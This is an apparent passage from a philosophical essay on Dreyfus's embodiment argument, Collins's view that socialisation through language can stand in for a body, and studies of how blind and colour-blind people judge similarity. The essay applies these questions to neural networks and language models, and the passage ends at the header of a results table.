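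His best example was a thought experiment in which a sealed computer sorts cubes into two stacks and an observer who can't see the program tries to work out its rule. The observer will probably find rules that are roughly right, but may never find the exact one, and could easily conclude, wrongly, that no program could sort the cubes that way. Similarly, our inability to state a rule for what people count as a chair or a game is weak evidence that no program could classify them as people do.

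Papert said much less about bodies. He noted that Dreyfus had given two reasons for human superiority: people have bodies, and their brains process information in uniquely human ways. Papert chose to concentrate on the brains. His main comment on the body was that building a mechanical arm fast enough for ping-pong is a routine engineering problem. So even if all his replies succeed, they don't settle whether a creature without human needs would find the same things relevant as people do.

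Papert suspected that the programs of the day did badly because they knew too little. Others tried to fix this by writing down what everybody knows. The most ambitious attempt was Douglas Lenat's Cyc project, which aimed to put common sense into a vast database. In *What Computers Still Can't Do*, Dreyfus (1992) discussed one of Lenat's examples: "Mary saw a dog in the window. She wanted it." Readers know that "it" is the dog. If the second sentence were "She pressed her nose up against it", they would know that "it" is the window. Dreyfus thought that they know this by imagining how they would feel and what they would do in front of the shop. Lenat answered that the database could describe perception, emotion and movement in enough detail for a computer to reason about people who have them. Dreyfus thought Lenat was confident of this but had given no argument for it.

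### What learned networks settled

For a long time, defenders of symbolic AI could ask what intelligence might be besides manipulating symbols. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two of the field's founders, counted the lack of a specific rival theory as the main evidence for their view. Dreyfus and his brother had suggested that the brain might store something like holograms of past situations and match new ones against them, but Dreyfus later admitted that the idea was unconvincing.

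Dreyfus found a better answer in neural networks, which are large sets of simple units joined by connections of different strengths. A training procedure adjusts the connections until the network gives the right outputs for a set of examples, so the designer doesn't write rules about features. The designer then hopes that the network will respond sensibly to new inputs. In 1992 Dreyfus welcomed these networks and called symbolic AI a "degenerating research program", meaning a scientific approach that begins with impressive results on a narrow range of problems and stalls when researchers try to extend it. He added that nobody had proved symbolic AI impossible. He had likewise accepted, in a letter to *The New York Review of Books*, that a list of past failures does not prove that intelligent machines are impossible.

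The later success of learned networks supports Dreyfus's attack on hand-written checklists. The vision models that sort photographs today learn their features from examples, because hand-written lists of features never worked nearly as well. But that success also counts against his claim that only an embodied being could do without a checklist. In 1972 he thought further progress was unlikely on a machine that could take dictation from any speaker. Phones now do this, and they have no more of a body than the computers he wrote about.

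Dreyfus had assumed that if people can't write down the rules for a skill, a digital computer can't acquire it. A neural network can run on an ordinary digital computer, which carries out explicit arithmetic at every step, yet nobody may be able to explain in terms of noses or edges how the network tells two faces apart. In this it closely resembles the sealed machine that sorts cubes. Papert was right that a computer could do such things, though programmers would not achieve them by listing traits, as Dreyfus had argued.

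Sharkey is sympathetic to Dreyfus but complains, in *Dreyfus on AI*, that he became too receptive to neural networks because he gave too little weight to consciousness. Dreyfus still wondered, however, whether neural networks' early successes would extend to harder problems, since symbolic AI's early successes had not.

### The argument about neural networks

He set out his main worry in a later paper. Dreyfus (2002), in *Intelligence without representation*, no longer argued that a computer can't recognise patterns. He argued that a network without a body would probably recognise the wrong ones. The argument has six steps:

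1. To learn human skills, a network must treat the same things as similar that people do.
2. Everything is similar to everything else in countless ways, so a set of examples always fits many different ideas of what counts as "the same type". The designer's idea is only one of them.
3. Something besides the examples must therefore narrow down how a learner generalises.
4. In humans, three things do this: the structure of the brain, the order and frequency of the experiences that a body has in the world, and what counts as satisfaction.
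5. A network that learns for itself without a body lacks the experiences and satisfactions that a human body provides.
6. Such a network is therefore very unlikely to generalise as people do.

The second step applies the problem of too many similarities to machine learning. Suppose a designer trains a network on pictures of wooden chairs, labelled "seat", and metal lamps, labelled "not a seat". The network classifies all of these pictures correctly, but then classifies a wooden lamp as a seat. The designer will say that it has failed to generalise, but it may have generalised correctly from wooden things to other wooden things, since nothing in the examples ruled this out. As Dreyfus put it, the mistake may only show that the network had been using a different definition of the type.

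More pictures would help with this mistake, since a few metal chairs would separate seats from wooden things. But other possibilities would remain, such as things with four legs or things photographed indoors. Dreyfus needed to explain why children, who face the same difficulty, mostly end up with the same idea of a seat.

### What narrows the options for humans

Dreyfus started with the brain. Some ways of grouping things are built into the perceptual system, so people don't have to learn them. For example, a dinner plate seen from the side still looks round, although it casts an oval on the eye. This is close to what Quine called an innate spacing of qualities. Of the three constraints, this one gives the least support to embodiment, because Dreyfus attributed it to the brain and the other two to the rest of the body. An engineer might build a similar starting point into a network.

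Dreyfus argued that brain structure can't be enough, because what a network learns also depends on which examples it meets early and often. A trainer can choose these examples, but when a creature learns by itself, its body helps determine them. Infants keep meeting things they can reach and hold. They find out early that a cup, a ball and a wooden brick each offer a certain kind of grip, so grip becomes an obvious way for things to be alike. A creature with wings or a trunk would meet a different series of examples in the same room.

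Experience then changes how the world looks to the learner, and the learner's new responses lead to new experiences. Merleau-Ponty called this loop the intentional arc. Dreyfus illustrated it with drivers and chess players. A learner driver changes gear when the speedometer reaches a certain number. With practice, she learns to hear when the engine is racing or straining, a difference that is hard to put into words. By the time she is an expert, two bends that once looked the same may look different, because one requires braking and the other only easing off the accelerator. Dreyfus also cited an estimate that a chess master can distinguish about 50,000 types of position.

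As people become more skilled, situations come to look alike or different to them depending on whether they call for the same action. If this is right, two learners with different bodies will judge similarity differently even if they begin with the same brain, because they can't respond to situations in the same ways.

The remaining constraint is what counts as success. A researcher who trains a network by reward decides what earns the reward, whereas a creature in the world relies on whether it ends up satisfied. It learns to treat situations as alike when similar responses to them have satisfied it. Water and juice are alike to someone who is thirsty, but not to someone with sticky hands, because only water will clean them.

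Satisfaction in this sense covers more than hunger and thirst. Merleau-Ponty thought that people and higher animals are always trying to get the best hold on whatever they are dealing with, which Dreyfus called getting a maximal grip. Gallery visitors step back from a large painting and lean in towards a small one until they can see both the whole and the details. They don't need to know the right distance in advance, because they can feel whether their position is improving. An expert tennis player adjusts the racket in the same way, without picturing the correct angle.

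Dreyfus wanted to explain learning without assuming that learners have a description of what they are looking for. He therefore had to explain how they could tell success from failure without representing their goal. He turned to the neuroscientist Walter Freeman, who had compared brain activity in rabbits to a ball rolling through a landscape of hills and valleys. Past successes and failures shape the landscape, and the activity settles into the nearest valley without anything in the brain representing where the bottom is.

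Freeman's theory makes the idea less mysterious, but it does little to show that a machine would need a biological body. A computer can also follow a slope downhill without a description of the bottom. The usual way of training a neural network does roughly this, changing the connections a little at a time in whichever direction reduces the error. The important difference for Dreyfus is that the rabbit's slope comes from what has been good or bad for the rabbit, while the network's comes from a measure of error that somebody chose.

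Dreyfus thought a machine would need more than a body. He borrowed an example from the anthropologist Pierre Bourdieu, who studied a society in which people exchange gifts. Someone who receives a gift there must wait and then give something different. Handing back an identical object straight away refuses the gift and is an insult, despite the similarity. People learn this by growing up in the practice, not simply by having a human body. A published summary of *Mind Over Machine*, which he wrote with his brother, attributes to him the view that human-like intelligence would require both a body and a society more or less like ours. He and Collins disagreed about whether a society would be enough without a body.

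### How overwhelming are the odds?

Dreyfus wrote that the odds are "overwhelming" against a disembodied network seeing the similarities that people see. This is a claim about what is likely, so a single success would not strictly refute it. He did not calculate the odds, which depend heavily on what one assumes.

Suppose a network has learned from some examples of seats and must now sort 20 new objects into seats and non-seats. There are 2^20, or 1,048,576, ways to do this. If people all agreed on one of them and the network was equally likely to choose any, its chance of matching them would be about one in a million, whether or not it had a body. Now suppose that the network's design and training give it a 90 per cent chance of agreeing with people about each object, independently of the others. Its chance of matching them on all 20 rises to about 12 per cent, and on average it will match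 them on 18. Since people don't fully agree with one another either, 18 out of 20 might be as close a match as anyone could reasonably expect.

The odds therefore depend on how closely the network's biases already resemble ours. Dreyfus gave good reasons to think that having a body pushes people towards similar biases. He was more tentative about whether his three constraints were the whole explanation, saying they "may be all that is needed". Even if they fully explain why humans agree, something else might give a machine similar biases. The fifth and sixth steps of his argument depend on the claim that nothing else could, and he did not argue for that claim separately.

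It is also unclear how human the body would have to be. The disembodied network that Dreyfus described as most alien to us has no up and down, no front and back, no inside and outside, no direction in which it moves more easily, and no feelings about success or failure. A dog has all of these, but it does not group lamps with other furniture. To argue that the body must be human rather than dog-like, Dreyfus has to rely on details such as hands that grip cups and knees that bend to sit in chairs. People who have never used their hands or legs would then be an important test of his argument. He discussed one such person, a woman called Madeleine, whose case is best considered alongside Collins's objection.

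### Is a machine that learns from human products disembodied?

Dreyfus aimed this argument mainly at networks that learn for themselves. He accepted that a trainer can decide which output goes with which input, and which examples come early and often. The trainer's own sense of similarity then partly guides the network, as a body guides a child. But the trainer corrects only the examples in the lesson, and the network may still generalize from them in a strange way. A network trained on people's odd-one-out choices receives a great many such corrections, which leave far fewer ways for it to generalize wrongly.

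Many current systems fall between the two cases Dreyfus considered. A language model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, and no teacher decides what it should treat as similar. In this sense it learns for itself, and it has no front or back. But it doesn't learn from the world in the way he imagined, because its text comes from people with bodies, who wrote mostly about what they had noticed, wanted, used and been hurt by.

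The human constraints on experience and satisfaction may reach such a model indirectly, through text and photographs. Cups appear often in text partly because people often pick them up. Photographs may also reflect these constraints, because photographers, much like the visitors in the gallery, usually stand where they can see the whole of a thing and its important details. But text is an inexact record of human experience. People write more about shipwrecks than about sitting down, though they sit down far more often, and they tend to leave out what everybody knows, which is the knowledge that Lenat's team had to spell out.

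If such a machine grouped things as people do, a defender of Dreyfus could answer in two ways. The defender could say that everyone whose words or pictures the machine learned from had together been its trainer. Dreyfus's argument would then still hold, but it would not apply to most of the machines people now use. Or the defender could count the machine as disembodied and accept that the odds of its grouping things this way were better than Dreyfus thought. On either answer, a machine would not need its own body if it could learn enough from creatures that have one.

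In *Embedded or embodied?*, a review of the 1992 book, Collins (1996) accepted the force of Dreyfus's arguments and predictions but found serious faults in their foundations. He thought the important question was how much of the knowledge people gain through their bodies can be passed on by talking.

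## Can a community's language make up for a missing body?

Collins built his answer on the later work of the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Wittgenstein asked what it means to go on in the same way. In his best-known example, in section 185, a pupil learning to write out series of numbers has done well in exercises up to 1,000. When the teacher asks him to keep adding 2 past 1,000, he writes 1,000, 1,004, 1,008, 1,012. The teacher objects, but the pupil thinks he is carrying on as before.

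Nothing the pupil wrote earlier rules out his version of the rule. The teacher's rule makes the nth number 2n. A rule that gives 2n for the first 500 numbers and 4n − 1,000 for the rest produces the same numbers up to 1,000, followed by 1,004. The teacher could explain that he must add 2 above 1,000 as well, but an explanation is only more words and examples, which the pupil can also interpret in an unexpected way. Similarly, the network that learned "seat" from wooden chairs and then accepted a wooden lamp had seen no example that ruled the lamp out.

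Wittgenstein compared the pupil to someone who responds to a pointing hand by looking from the fingertip back to the wrist. Most people look from the wrist towards the fingertip without first considering what the finger might mean, and teachers rely on this when they point. On his account, people go on in the same way because they share such reactions and have had similar training, and no further rule underlies this. The philosopher Saul Kripke later drew a sceptical argument about meaning from the example, but Collins needed only the simpler point about reactions and training.

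In sections 241 and 242 of the *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein argued that people who communicate must agree in their judgements as well as their definitions. Two carpenters who define a metre the same way could not build anything together from their measurements if one regularly found a plank to be two metres long and the other found it to be three. Similarly, two people might both define a chair as a seat with a back for one person, but they could not use the word to communicate if they disagreed about most of the things that count as seats or backs. They can still disagree about some cases, as people do in the odd-one-out task. Wittgenstein described the agreement that communication requires as agreement in "form of life", meaning the shared activities and reactions that give words their use, and distinguished it from agreement in opinions.

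### Is a form of life biological or social?

Wittgenstein used the phrase "form of life" only a handful of times and never defined it, so his readers disagree about what people have to share. Some take a form of life to be mainly biological, because he wrote that giving orders, asking questions and chatting are as much a part of our natural history as walking and eating. Looking where someone points seems to be a reaction of this kind. Others take it to be social, because he also called following a rule a custom, like playing chess, which people have to learn. The philosopher Stanley Cavell thought it was both, covering the differences between human societies as well as those between humans and other animals.

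Collins takes the social reading, as the sociologist David Bloor did before him. In *Expertise Revisited I*, Collins and Evans (2015) write that a group's understanding of the world comes from its language and practices. They add that only a minority of philosophers accept this interpretation.

The example of the pupil suggests that agreement requires both training and some shared reactions. Training can correct him only if he responds to a frown or a "no" roughly as other children do, since otherwise he will misunderstand the correction too. But this doesn't settle what he must be made of. Quine showed that any learner needs some initial sense of similarity, and designers could in principle give a machine suitable starting reactions.

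### The lion and the rabbit

Wittgenstein remarked that if a lion could talk, we could not understand it. Dreyfus put this down to the lion's body. Lions' knees don't bend as ours do, for example, so a lion would have no use for our concept of a chair. In his 1996 review of Dreyfus's book, Collins agreed about lions in general but not about every individual lion. He imagined a cub that had the capacity for conversation and grew up among people. It would learn to talk about chairs, and to recognise them, "in spite of its funny legs".

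The example combines two claims. The first, the social embodiment thesis, is that a species' typical body shapes its language, and Collins and Dreyfus agree on this. The second, the minimal embodiment thesis, is that an individual needs only enough of a body to take part in the community's talk. Collins (2008), in *The New Orthodoxy*, suggested that this minimal body might be a brain, a larynx and ears, or something equivalent, though he left the details open.

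Collins compared language to a rabbit's genes. A rabbit that has lost two legs can't run from a fox and will probably die soon. If it mates first, though, its young will have four good legs, because its genes carry the form of the species and not its own injuries. Collins thought language does something similar for people, since a person with a very unusual body may still speak the same language as everyone else. The comparison makes the claim clear but doesn't support it. A rabbit is born with its genes, but a child has to learn a language, and the child's body could affect how much of it they learn.

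Collins and Evans add two limits. First, a community needs some members who practise what it talks about. If everyone discussed tennis and nobody played it, the language of tennis would become distorted or die out. Second, talk can help people understand a practice but can't teach them to perform it, so nobody learns to ride a bicycle through conversation.

Collins (2016), in *Interactional Expertise and Embodiment*, called a human with a body but no socialisation "unimaginable". This is too strong as a claim about similarity, because newborns have had almost no socialisation but, if Quine was right, already have some sense of what is alike.

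### When do two movements count as the same action?

Collins had another reason for putting society before the body. With the philosopher Martin Kusch, he divided human actions into two types. A mimeomorphic action is one that somebody can copy by repeating the outward behaviour, such as giving a salute or keying in a telephone number. A polimorphic action requires different behaviour on different occasions, so a person needs some grasp of the society to perform it. Greeting is polimorphic, because someone who greeted a friend with the same words and smile every day would soon seem to be joking or unwell.

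Conversely, the same movement can be used for different actions. A person signing their name might be paying a bill, finishing a love letter or surrendering a country.

Someone who compared only movements would judge signing a cheque to be similar to signing a surrender, and a nod to be different from a handshake. To recognise that the nod and the handshake are similar because both are greetings, they would have to know how people live together. Bourdieu's returned gift is another example.

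Cycling involves both types of action. Engineers have built machines that balance on a bicycle, using gyroscopes and feedback. Collins even thought that a person could balance by consciously following instructions if they rode on an asteroid, where very weak gravity would make the bicycle topple extremely slowly. Riding in traffic, however, requires knowing what other road users expect, which differs between China and America.

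In 2008 Collins thought that no foreseeable machine could drive in traffic. Driverless taxis now carry passengers through ordinary streets in some Chinese and American cities, although they were not socialised as people are. Engineers developed them using recordings of human driving, simulated practice and many explicit rules. Collins was right that a driver must respond to local conventions, but he concluded too quickly that a machine could learn them only through human socialisation.

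### Madeleine

Lenat, who led the Cyc project, answered Dreyfus with the case of a patient whom the neurologist Oliver Sacks called Madeleine in *The Man Who Mistook His Wife for a Hat* (1985). She was born blind and with cerebral palsy, and at 60 she had never used her hands. Her family had looked after her and read to her all her life, and Sacks found her fluent, intelligent and well read. Lenat argued that if Madeleine could master language without the normal use of a body, then so could a computer.

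Collins accepted what Lenat said about Madeleine but not Lenat's conclusion about computers. He thought she could talk as other people do because she had spent her life talking with them. Computers had never taken part in such conversations, and nobody knew how to include them.

Dreyfus replied that Madeleine did have a body, with an inside and an outside, a front and a back, and needs such as hunger. The philosopher Evan Selinger sided with Dreyfus on this point, although in *Interactional expertise and embodiment* (Selinger, Dreyfus and Collins, 2007) he called Collins's evidence about learning through language valuable. In *On interactional expertise* (2004), Selinger and Mix had already accused Collins of misunderstanding embodiment. According to Collins's summary, they objected that he had treated the body as the sum of its parts, as though one could take away the eyes and limbs and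 see what remained.

Dreyfus's reply that Madeleine still had a front, a back and needs works against Lenat, since a computer on a desk has none of these. But if these are enough, an individual can do without gripping hands and bending knees, which weakens Dreyfus's case for a specifically human body because it relied on them. Collins pointed out that cats and dogs also have a front, a back and needs, so these can't explain why Madeleine could talk about chairs with her nurses and a dog could not.

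Collins also softened his position later. He concluded that his talking lion had been fanciful, because many cats and dogs grow up in human families without learning to speak, and researchers who raised chimpanzees among people had little more success. Madeleine had a human brain, which had evolved along with human bodies, and a computer doesn't start with that advantage. He left open whether engineers could build something with the same capacity for language. In the end, neither man thought Madeleine's case settled what a computer could do.

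According to Sacks, Madeleine began to use her hands after he asked the nurses to leave her food slightly out of reach. At first she worked out what she was holding from its parts, identifying a bagel as round bread with a hole in it. Soon she recognized familiar objects at once. If Sacks was right, she had learned enough from a lifetime of conversation and reading to identify things she had never handled, but she became quick at it only with practice.

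This evidence is weak. Collins and Evans themselves warn that Sacks is not a reliable source on this point, because he was writing for a different purpose. He also did not test which things Madeleine found alike.

### The imitation game

Collins and Evans use the term "interactional expertise" for the ability to talk like a member of a group, gained by spending time in its conversations. Their strong interactional hypothesis is that someone who has only talked with practitioners can, in principle, do as well as the practitioners in any test that uses language alone.

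They tested this with the imitation game, the parlour game that inspired Alan Turing's test for machines. A judge who belongs to a group questions two hidden people, one who also belongs to it and one who is pretending to, and tries to work out from their answers which is which. In the colour experiments, colour-blind people pretended to see colours normally, and Collins reports that judges could not tell them from people who did. He attributes this to colour-blind people spending their lives among others who talk about colour.

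Collins and Evans then tested people who had been blind from a very early age. They did not really believe their own hypothesis and wanted to find where it failed, so they were surprised when even this test did not expose a limit.

In the most elaborate game, Collins himself was the pretender. He had by then spent nearly ten years among physicists trying to detect gravitational waves, the faint ripples in space produced by violent events such as black hole collisions. He and a real specialist answered the same questions, and other specialists, who knew that only one of them was a physicist, compared the answers. The journalist Jim Giles reported in *Nature* in 2006 that seven of the nine judges could not decide and the other two picked Collins as the physicist.

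The organisers had made the game easier for him by banning mathematical questions, editing the answers to remove differences of style, and leaving out personal questions, such as who had supervised his doctorate. Collins and Evans say this openly, and a test of understanding should ignore writing style. But the ban on mathematics excluded much of what physicists do from the test.

A pass also means only that the test did not detect a difference. Suppose six out of ten judges correctly identify the pretender. If all ten were guessing, six or more would be right about 38 per cent of the time, so this result would not show whether the judges were guessing or had a modest ability to spot the pretender. In later versions of the game, however, judges identified men posing as women, and women posing as men, more often than chance would explain.

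Collins showed more clearly what he had learned in an argument with Barry Barish, the director of the LIGO gravitational-wave project. Barish said in 2000 that a prototype with 40-metre arms had already reached the low noise level the full detector would need, and that the rest would come from making the arms a hundred times longer. Collins asked whether the prototype had used power recycling, a way of building up more light in the detector, as the full version would. Barish said it had not, and agreed that the new arrangement could introduce noise of its own, though he regarded this as an engineering problem.

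So Barish was treating the two detectors as alike except in size, and Collins had found another difference that might matter. Collins was drawing on the views of a dissatisfied LIGO scientist, but he had to see where the doubt applied during a live argument, and he had never built or run a detector.

### What can a test in words show about similarity?

A colour-blind person can say that a ripe tomato is closer in colour to a strawberry than to a lettuce leaf, because they have often heard tomatoes and strawberries described as red. But they might well fail to pick the odd one out among three unlabelled squares of paint, two red and one green. Conversation helps with these comparisons only when people have names for the things being compared.

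Passing the imitation game shows that someone knows which named things their community treats as alike. It may also show, as with Collins and the detectors, that they can extend this knowledge to new cases described to them. It doesn't show that they could sort the new things by looking at them or picking them up. For many purposes that doesn't matter, since people can ask each other what colour a thing is. Researchers who test shared similarity judgements should still state whether they used names, descriptions or the things themselves.

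### Is learning from the internet a kind of socialisation?

A language model is a more extreme case than Madeleine, because it has read far more than any person and has no body at all. Collins (2024), in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, accepts that such models come closer to socialisation than any earlier kind of AI, because they pick up patterns from the language people use instead of following hand-written rules. But he denies that learning from the internet is the same as growing up in a society.

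Collins begins with early childhood, when children learn from a few people they trust, who keep using the same words for the same things. If their parents called a rattle a rattle one day and a dog the next, they would never learn to name anything. Collins speculates that this consistency gives children their first idea of a stable world and of truth, and that their moral sense builds on it. A language model skips this stage and begins with written language, which children usually learn at school.

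The internet also lacks the limits a family sets. It contains every sort of opinion, and the people with the strangest views are often the most active. Collins imagined a baby who could miraculously read but had only the internet to learn from. He thought that even with a human mind, the baby would never form a stable picture of the world.

Companies have to correct their models afterwards, for instance by training them on people's ratings of their answers. Collins calls this retrospective socialisation and compares the programmers to substitute parents. One of his worries is that a few rich companies decide what the models learn this way.

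As an example of the damage, he gave a list of six books that ChatGPT attributed to him. One had an error in its title and the wrong date, one did not seem to exist, and two were altered versions of other people's books.

These arguments are much stronger for disputed facts and morals than for everyday similarity. Collins says that models learn to write fluent English because nearly everyone who writes online is fluent. By the same reasoning, they should learn which ordinary things are alike, because nearly everyone online agrees about that too. Even people who disagree about vaccines agree that a rattle is not a dog. This reasoning doesn't extend to the list of books, because very little text mentions Collins's publications and a model can easily make up plausible ones. Collins asserts without argument that the baby who could read would fail.

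He does not say that a machine would need a human body. In 2008 he wrote that a machine with a real place in society could become fluent "without much in the way of a body". In 2024 he suggested raising one in a family, which would require it to understand speech and recognise objects at least as well as a physically disabled child.

### What people know before they write it down

In a later paper, *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, Collins and the computer scientist Simon Thorne (2026) turn to the things people say to each other but don't write down. They return to a survey in which Collins sent some gravitational-wave physicists a paper that challenged the standard design of their detectors. A physics professor had written the paper, it looked professional, and one of the physicists praised its clear figures and well-explained equations. But all the physicists classed it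 with the work of cranks and decided to ignore it. Among other things, they had never heard of the author or the journal, and they recognised a familiar sort of attack on Einstein's theory of relativity.

Collins and Thorne argue that people learn to make this judgement largely through conversation in small groups of experts, which language models can't join. But some of the clues were in writing, such as the author's publications and the way the journal's contributors cited each other. Collins and Thorne accept that a model might arrive at similar standards from written sources, but object that it would then dismiss every truly original idea, since new ideas have little written support. Physicists also run that risk, and one in the survey said he knew he might be missing "an unknown Einstein".

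Their example of an early type of carbon dioxide laser is more convincing. Scientists who built one from a circuit diagram would naturally stand its heavy capacitor, a device for storing charge, on the bench, and the laser didn't work. Those who knew a group with a working laser tended to copy its layout, with the capacitor upside down in a frame just above the top electrode. This kept the connecting wire short, which was essential, though a builder could copy the layout without knowing why it worked. Both lasers matched the same diagram. Until somebody wrote about the length of the wire, neither a person nor a machine could have learned from the diagram that it mattered.

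### The goat and the car

Collins and Thorne also ran a small test with a new version of the Monty Hall problem, a well-known game-show puzzle in which a car is behind one of three doors and a goat is behind each of the others. A contestant picks door A, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens door C to reveal a goat. The contestant should switch to door B, because the chance that the car is behind A is still one third, which leaves two thirds for B.

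In 2023 the writer Colin Fraser gave ChatGPT a version of the Monty Hall problem in which the doors were made of glass. ChatGPT still recommended switching, even though the contestant could see what was behind them. Later versions of ChatGPT answered correctly. Collins and Thorne think this was because people had discussed Fraser's puzzle online or developers had stepped in, not because the models had become better at reasoning.

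They therefore wrote a version that nobody had discussed, in which survivors play the game after an apocalypse. In April 2025 they gave it to 20 models, all of which advised the contestant to switch and win the car. They also explained the original puzzle to a group of people and asked them about the new one. All ten people whose answers they used considered that a goat might now be worth more than a car. A contestant who wants the goat should keep door A, which has a two-thirds chance of hiding one. One person chose door C, where the goat was already visible.

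The models treated the new puzzle as the same type of problem as the old one, while the people noticed that the new setting could change what the contestant wanted. Dreyfus would have expected this sort of difference, because people get hungry and machines don't.

However, the comparison is less clear than it looks. Collins and Thorne received 14 human replies and discarded four. Two of the discarded replies said only yes or no, so we can't know whether their writers had thought about the goat. Ten of the 20 models were versions of ChatGPT or Gemini, so the 20 were hardly independent of one another. All 20 are also now several generations old.

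The result also does not show that the models lacked information people get from having bodies. The human participants had never lived through an apocalypse either. They had presumably learned about survival from stories and conversation, and there is plenty of writing about goats and petrol shortages. One model even wrote that resources would be scarce, but then wrote that the maths was unchanged. It seems not to have used what it had learned from text. Collins and Thorne describe a similar failure, which other researchers call overshadowing, in which a very familiar answer leads a model to overlook the details of the question. When asked for the chance that a dead cat would be alive after a day in a box with a nuclear isotope, GPT-4o answered 50 per cent, as if this were the famous Schrödinger's cat puzzle.

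Collins and Thorne expected models to solve the apocalypse puzzle within a year or two of its publication, because the models could then learn the answer from people. This makes Collins and Thorne's explanation hard to test with the same puzzle. It would be supported if newer models failed, but success wouldn't clearly count against it, because the paper may have been in their training data. A fairer test would use new puzzles each time and keep them off the internet.

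Their explanation does not easily cover one existing result. After ChatGPT had learned to deal with glass doors, Collins tried a version with solid doors in which the goats had left droppings on their way in. ChatGPT handled it perfectly. Even if it had read about the glass doors, it still had to work out that droppings could reveal where the goats were, just as glass would. Collins and Thorne admit they don't know how it did this.

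### Why might text not be enough?

If human bodies have shaped human language, as Collins and Dreyfus both believed, then text should carry some of that influence to a machine. Collins can answer that text is only part of language. He and Evans use "language" to mean the whole practice of talking with other people, including much that speakers know but could not explain. The laser example shows that people can pass on a useful distinction for some time before anyone writes it down, and they may never write down how high a tree stump should be to sit on comfortably.

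A written text also can't respond to what a learner does. Wittgenstein's pupil learns of his mistake because the teacher objects to what he wrote. During its main training, a language model is corrected whenever it predicts the wrong next word, but the correction comes from a sentence that somebody wrote for another reader. Training on people's ratings is closer to the pupil's situation, since people then react to what the model itself has produced. The raters see only its words, though, and would have no chance to notice if it misjudged the height of a stump.

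These gaps are a reason to expect uneven results rather than complete failure. A model that learns from text should agree with people most about similarities they often mention, such as between cats and dogs, and less about those they notice only by handling things. If Collins is right, people who are blind or were born without hands should likewise agree with everyone else about the similarities that come up in conversation. Any differences should appear mainly where people rely on their eyes or hands and seldom say what they find.

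## Do people with different bodies or senses judge similarity differently?

Colour is a hard test of how well language can make up for a missing sense, because people perceive it only by sight. Someone blind from birth can learn the shape of a cup by holding it, but has to learn from other people that orange is closer to red than to blue.

Shepard and Cooper (1992), in *Representation of Colors in the Blind, Color-Blind, and Normally Sighted*, had people rank every pair of nine colours by similarity. They used multidimensional scaling, a method that turns such rankings into a map on which similar items lie close together. For people with normal vision, the map is a circle that runs from red through orange, yellow, green, blue and violet, and back to red.

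When the colour-blind participants had only the names of the colours, their rankings produced the same circle, but when they saw the colours themselves, the circle collapsed along the line between red and green. It is not obvious that either result shows their real judgment of similarity.

Colour names can change how colour-blind people judge colours in front of them. Saysani (2017), in *How the Blind “See” Colour*, gave coloured cards to people with severe red–green colour-blindness, and their map collapsed in the same way. When the cards also had the colours' names printed on them, the map widened again. The participants may have seen the cards differently, or they may just have taken the names into account.

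Results for people blind from birth conflict. An early version of Shepard and Cooper's study, presented in 1975, included six of them, along with 11 colour-blind and 14 sighted people. *Age at Onset of Blindness and the Development of the Semantics* (Marmor, 1978) reports that the six separated warm colours from cool ones but showed almost no finer order, and that they varied a good deal. Marmor ran a similar test with 16 students who had been blind since infancy, 16 who had lost their sight at around age 15, and 16 who were sighted. This time the early-blind group produced a colour circle too, with only two pairs of neighbours swapped (gold with yellow, and purple with violet).

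However, individual students differed widely. A two-dimensional map accounted for 79 per cent of the variation in the sighted students' rankings but only 44 per cent in the early-blind students' rankings. The figure for individual sighted students ranged from 66 to 87 per cent, while one early-blind student reached 83 per cent and another only 8. People can evidently learn the order of the colours without sight, though sight makes this much more likely.

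Few of the early-blind students remembered any lessons about colour. They mostly mentioned chance conversations about things like rubies and sunsets, and advice on how to dress to please sighted people. Marmor pointed out that grammar also contains clues. English speakers may call a green "bluish" but would not call a yellow that, because green lies between yellow and blue. Someone who noticed which colours go with which "-ish" words could work out a good part of the colour circle. If they suddenly gained their sight, they still could not point to the orange thing in a room, and Marmor thought their knowledge of colour lacked this ability.

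Language may also pass on vaguer associations. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018), in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, found that early-blind people think of red as heavier than yellow, as sighted people do, but less strongly. Saysani (2019), in *How the Blind Hear Colour*, asked people to match tones to named colours. Blind people chose much the same tones as sighted people, except that they did not distinguish red from green.

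### Verbs of seeing

A person could memorise the order of the few common colour names, but it would be harder to memorise how alike "peek", "glimpse", "stare" and several dozen other verbs are. Bedny, Koster-Hale and colleagues (2019), in *There's more to "sparkle" than meets the eye*, asked 25 people blind from birth and 22 sighted people to rate the similarity of 2,041 pairs of verbs from 1 to 7. Each person took six to eight hours over two to four weeks. The researchers included pairs such as "to carrot" and "to potato" to check that people were paying attention.

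They also collected ratings from 266 sighted people online to measure how closely two sighted groups would agree. For verbs of seeing, the average ratings of the sighted participants correlated with the online ratings at 0.84, and those of the blind participants at 0.81. For verbs of giving off light, such as "sparkle" and "glow", the correlations were 0.91 and 0.93. The blind participants therefore agreed with the online group about as well as the sighted participants did. Blind people also agreed with each other about these verbs as much as sighted people did, unlike in the colour studies.

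Blind and sighted people both arranged the light verbs by how intense and how steady the light is. "Flash" and "blaze" describe intense light, while "twinkle" and "glow" describe faint light. But "flash" resembles "twinkle" in that both describe light that comes and goes. Sounds also differ in intensity and steadiness, which may help blind people understand the words.

Bedny and colleagues think it unlikely that the blind participants had only learned which words people use in similar sentences, partly because blind people can define such verbs and use them sensibly. In 1985, Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman described a blind four-year-old called Kelli who held out her hands when told to look. When they asked her to stop her mother from seeing an object, she hid it in her pocket. These responses showed, as similarity ratings alone could not have, that Kelli connected "look" with her own way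 of examining things and understood that her mother did it differently.

For verbs of touch and sound, however, blind people agreed with one another more than sighted people did. For touch verbs, the average correlation between one person's ratings and the rest of their group's was 0.71 among blind people and 0.58 among sighted people. Bedny and colleagues suspect that blind people agree more because these words matter more in their conversations, and doubt that a better sense of touch is the reason.

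### Parrots, ostriches and giraffes

A blind person who has never touched an elephant has to learn what it looks like from other people or infer it. Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, compared these two explanations. If blind people mainly remember descriptions, they should agree most with sighted people about features that are easy to put into words. If they mainly infer appearance from the kind of animal, they should agree most about features that are typical of that kind. For example, someone who knows that robins are birds can infer that they have wings and feathers.

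Twenty blind and 20 sighted people sorted cards naming 30 animals into piles, first by one feature and then by another. The researchers also asked them to describe their piles, and measured how consistently the sighted people used the same few words. A higher score in the last column of the table means a feature was easier to describe.

| Animals sorted by | Average correlation of a sighted person with the sighted group | Average correlation of a blind person with the sighted group | Ease of description |
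|---|---|---|---|
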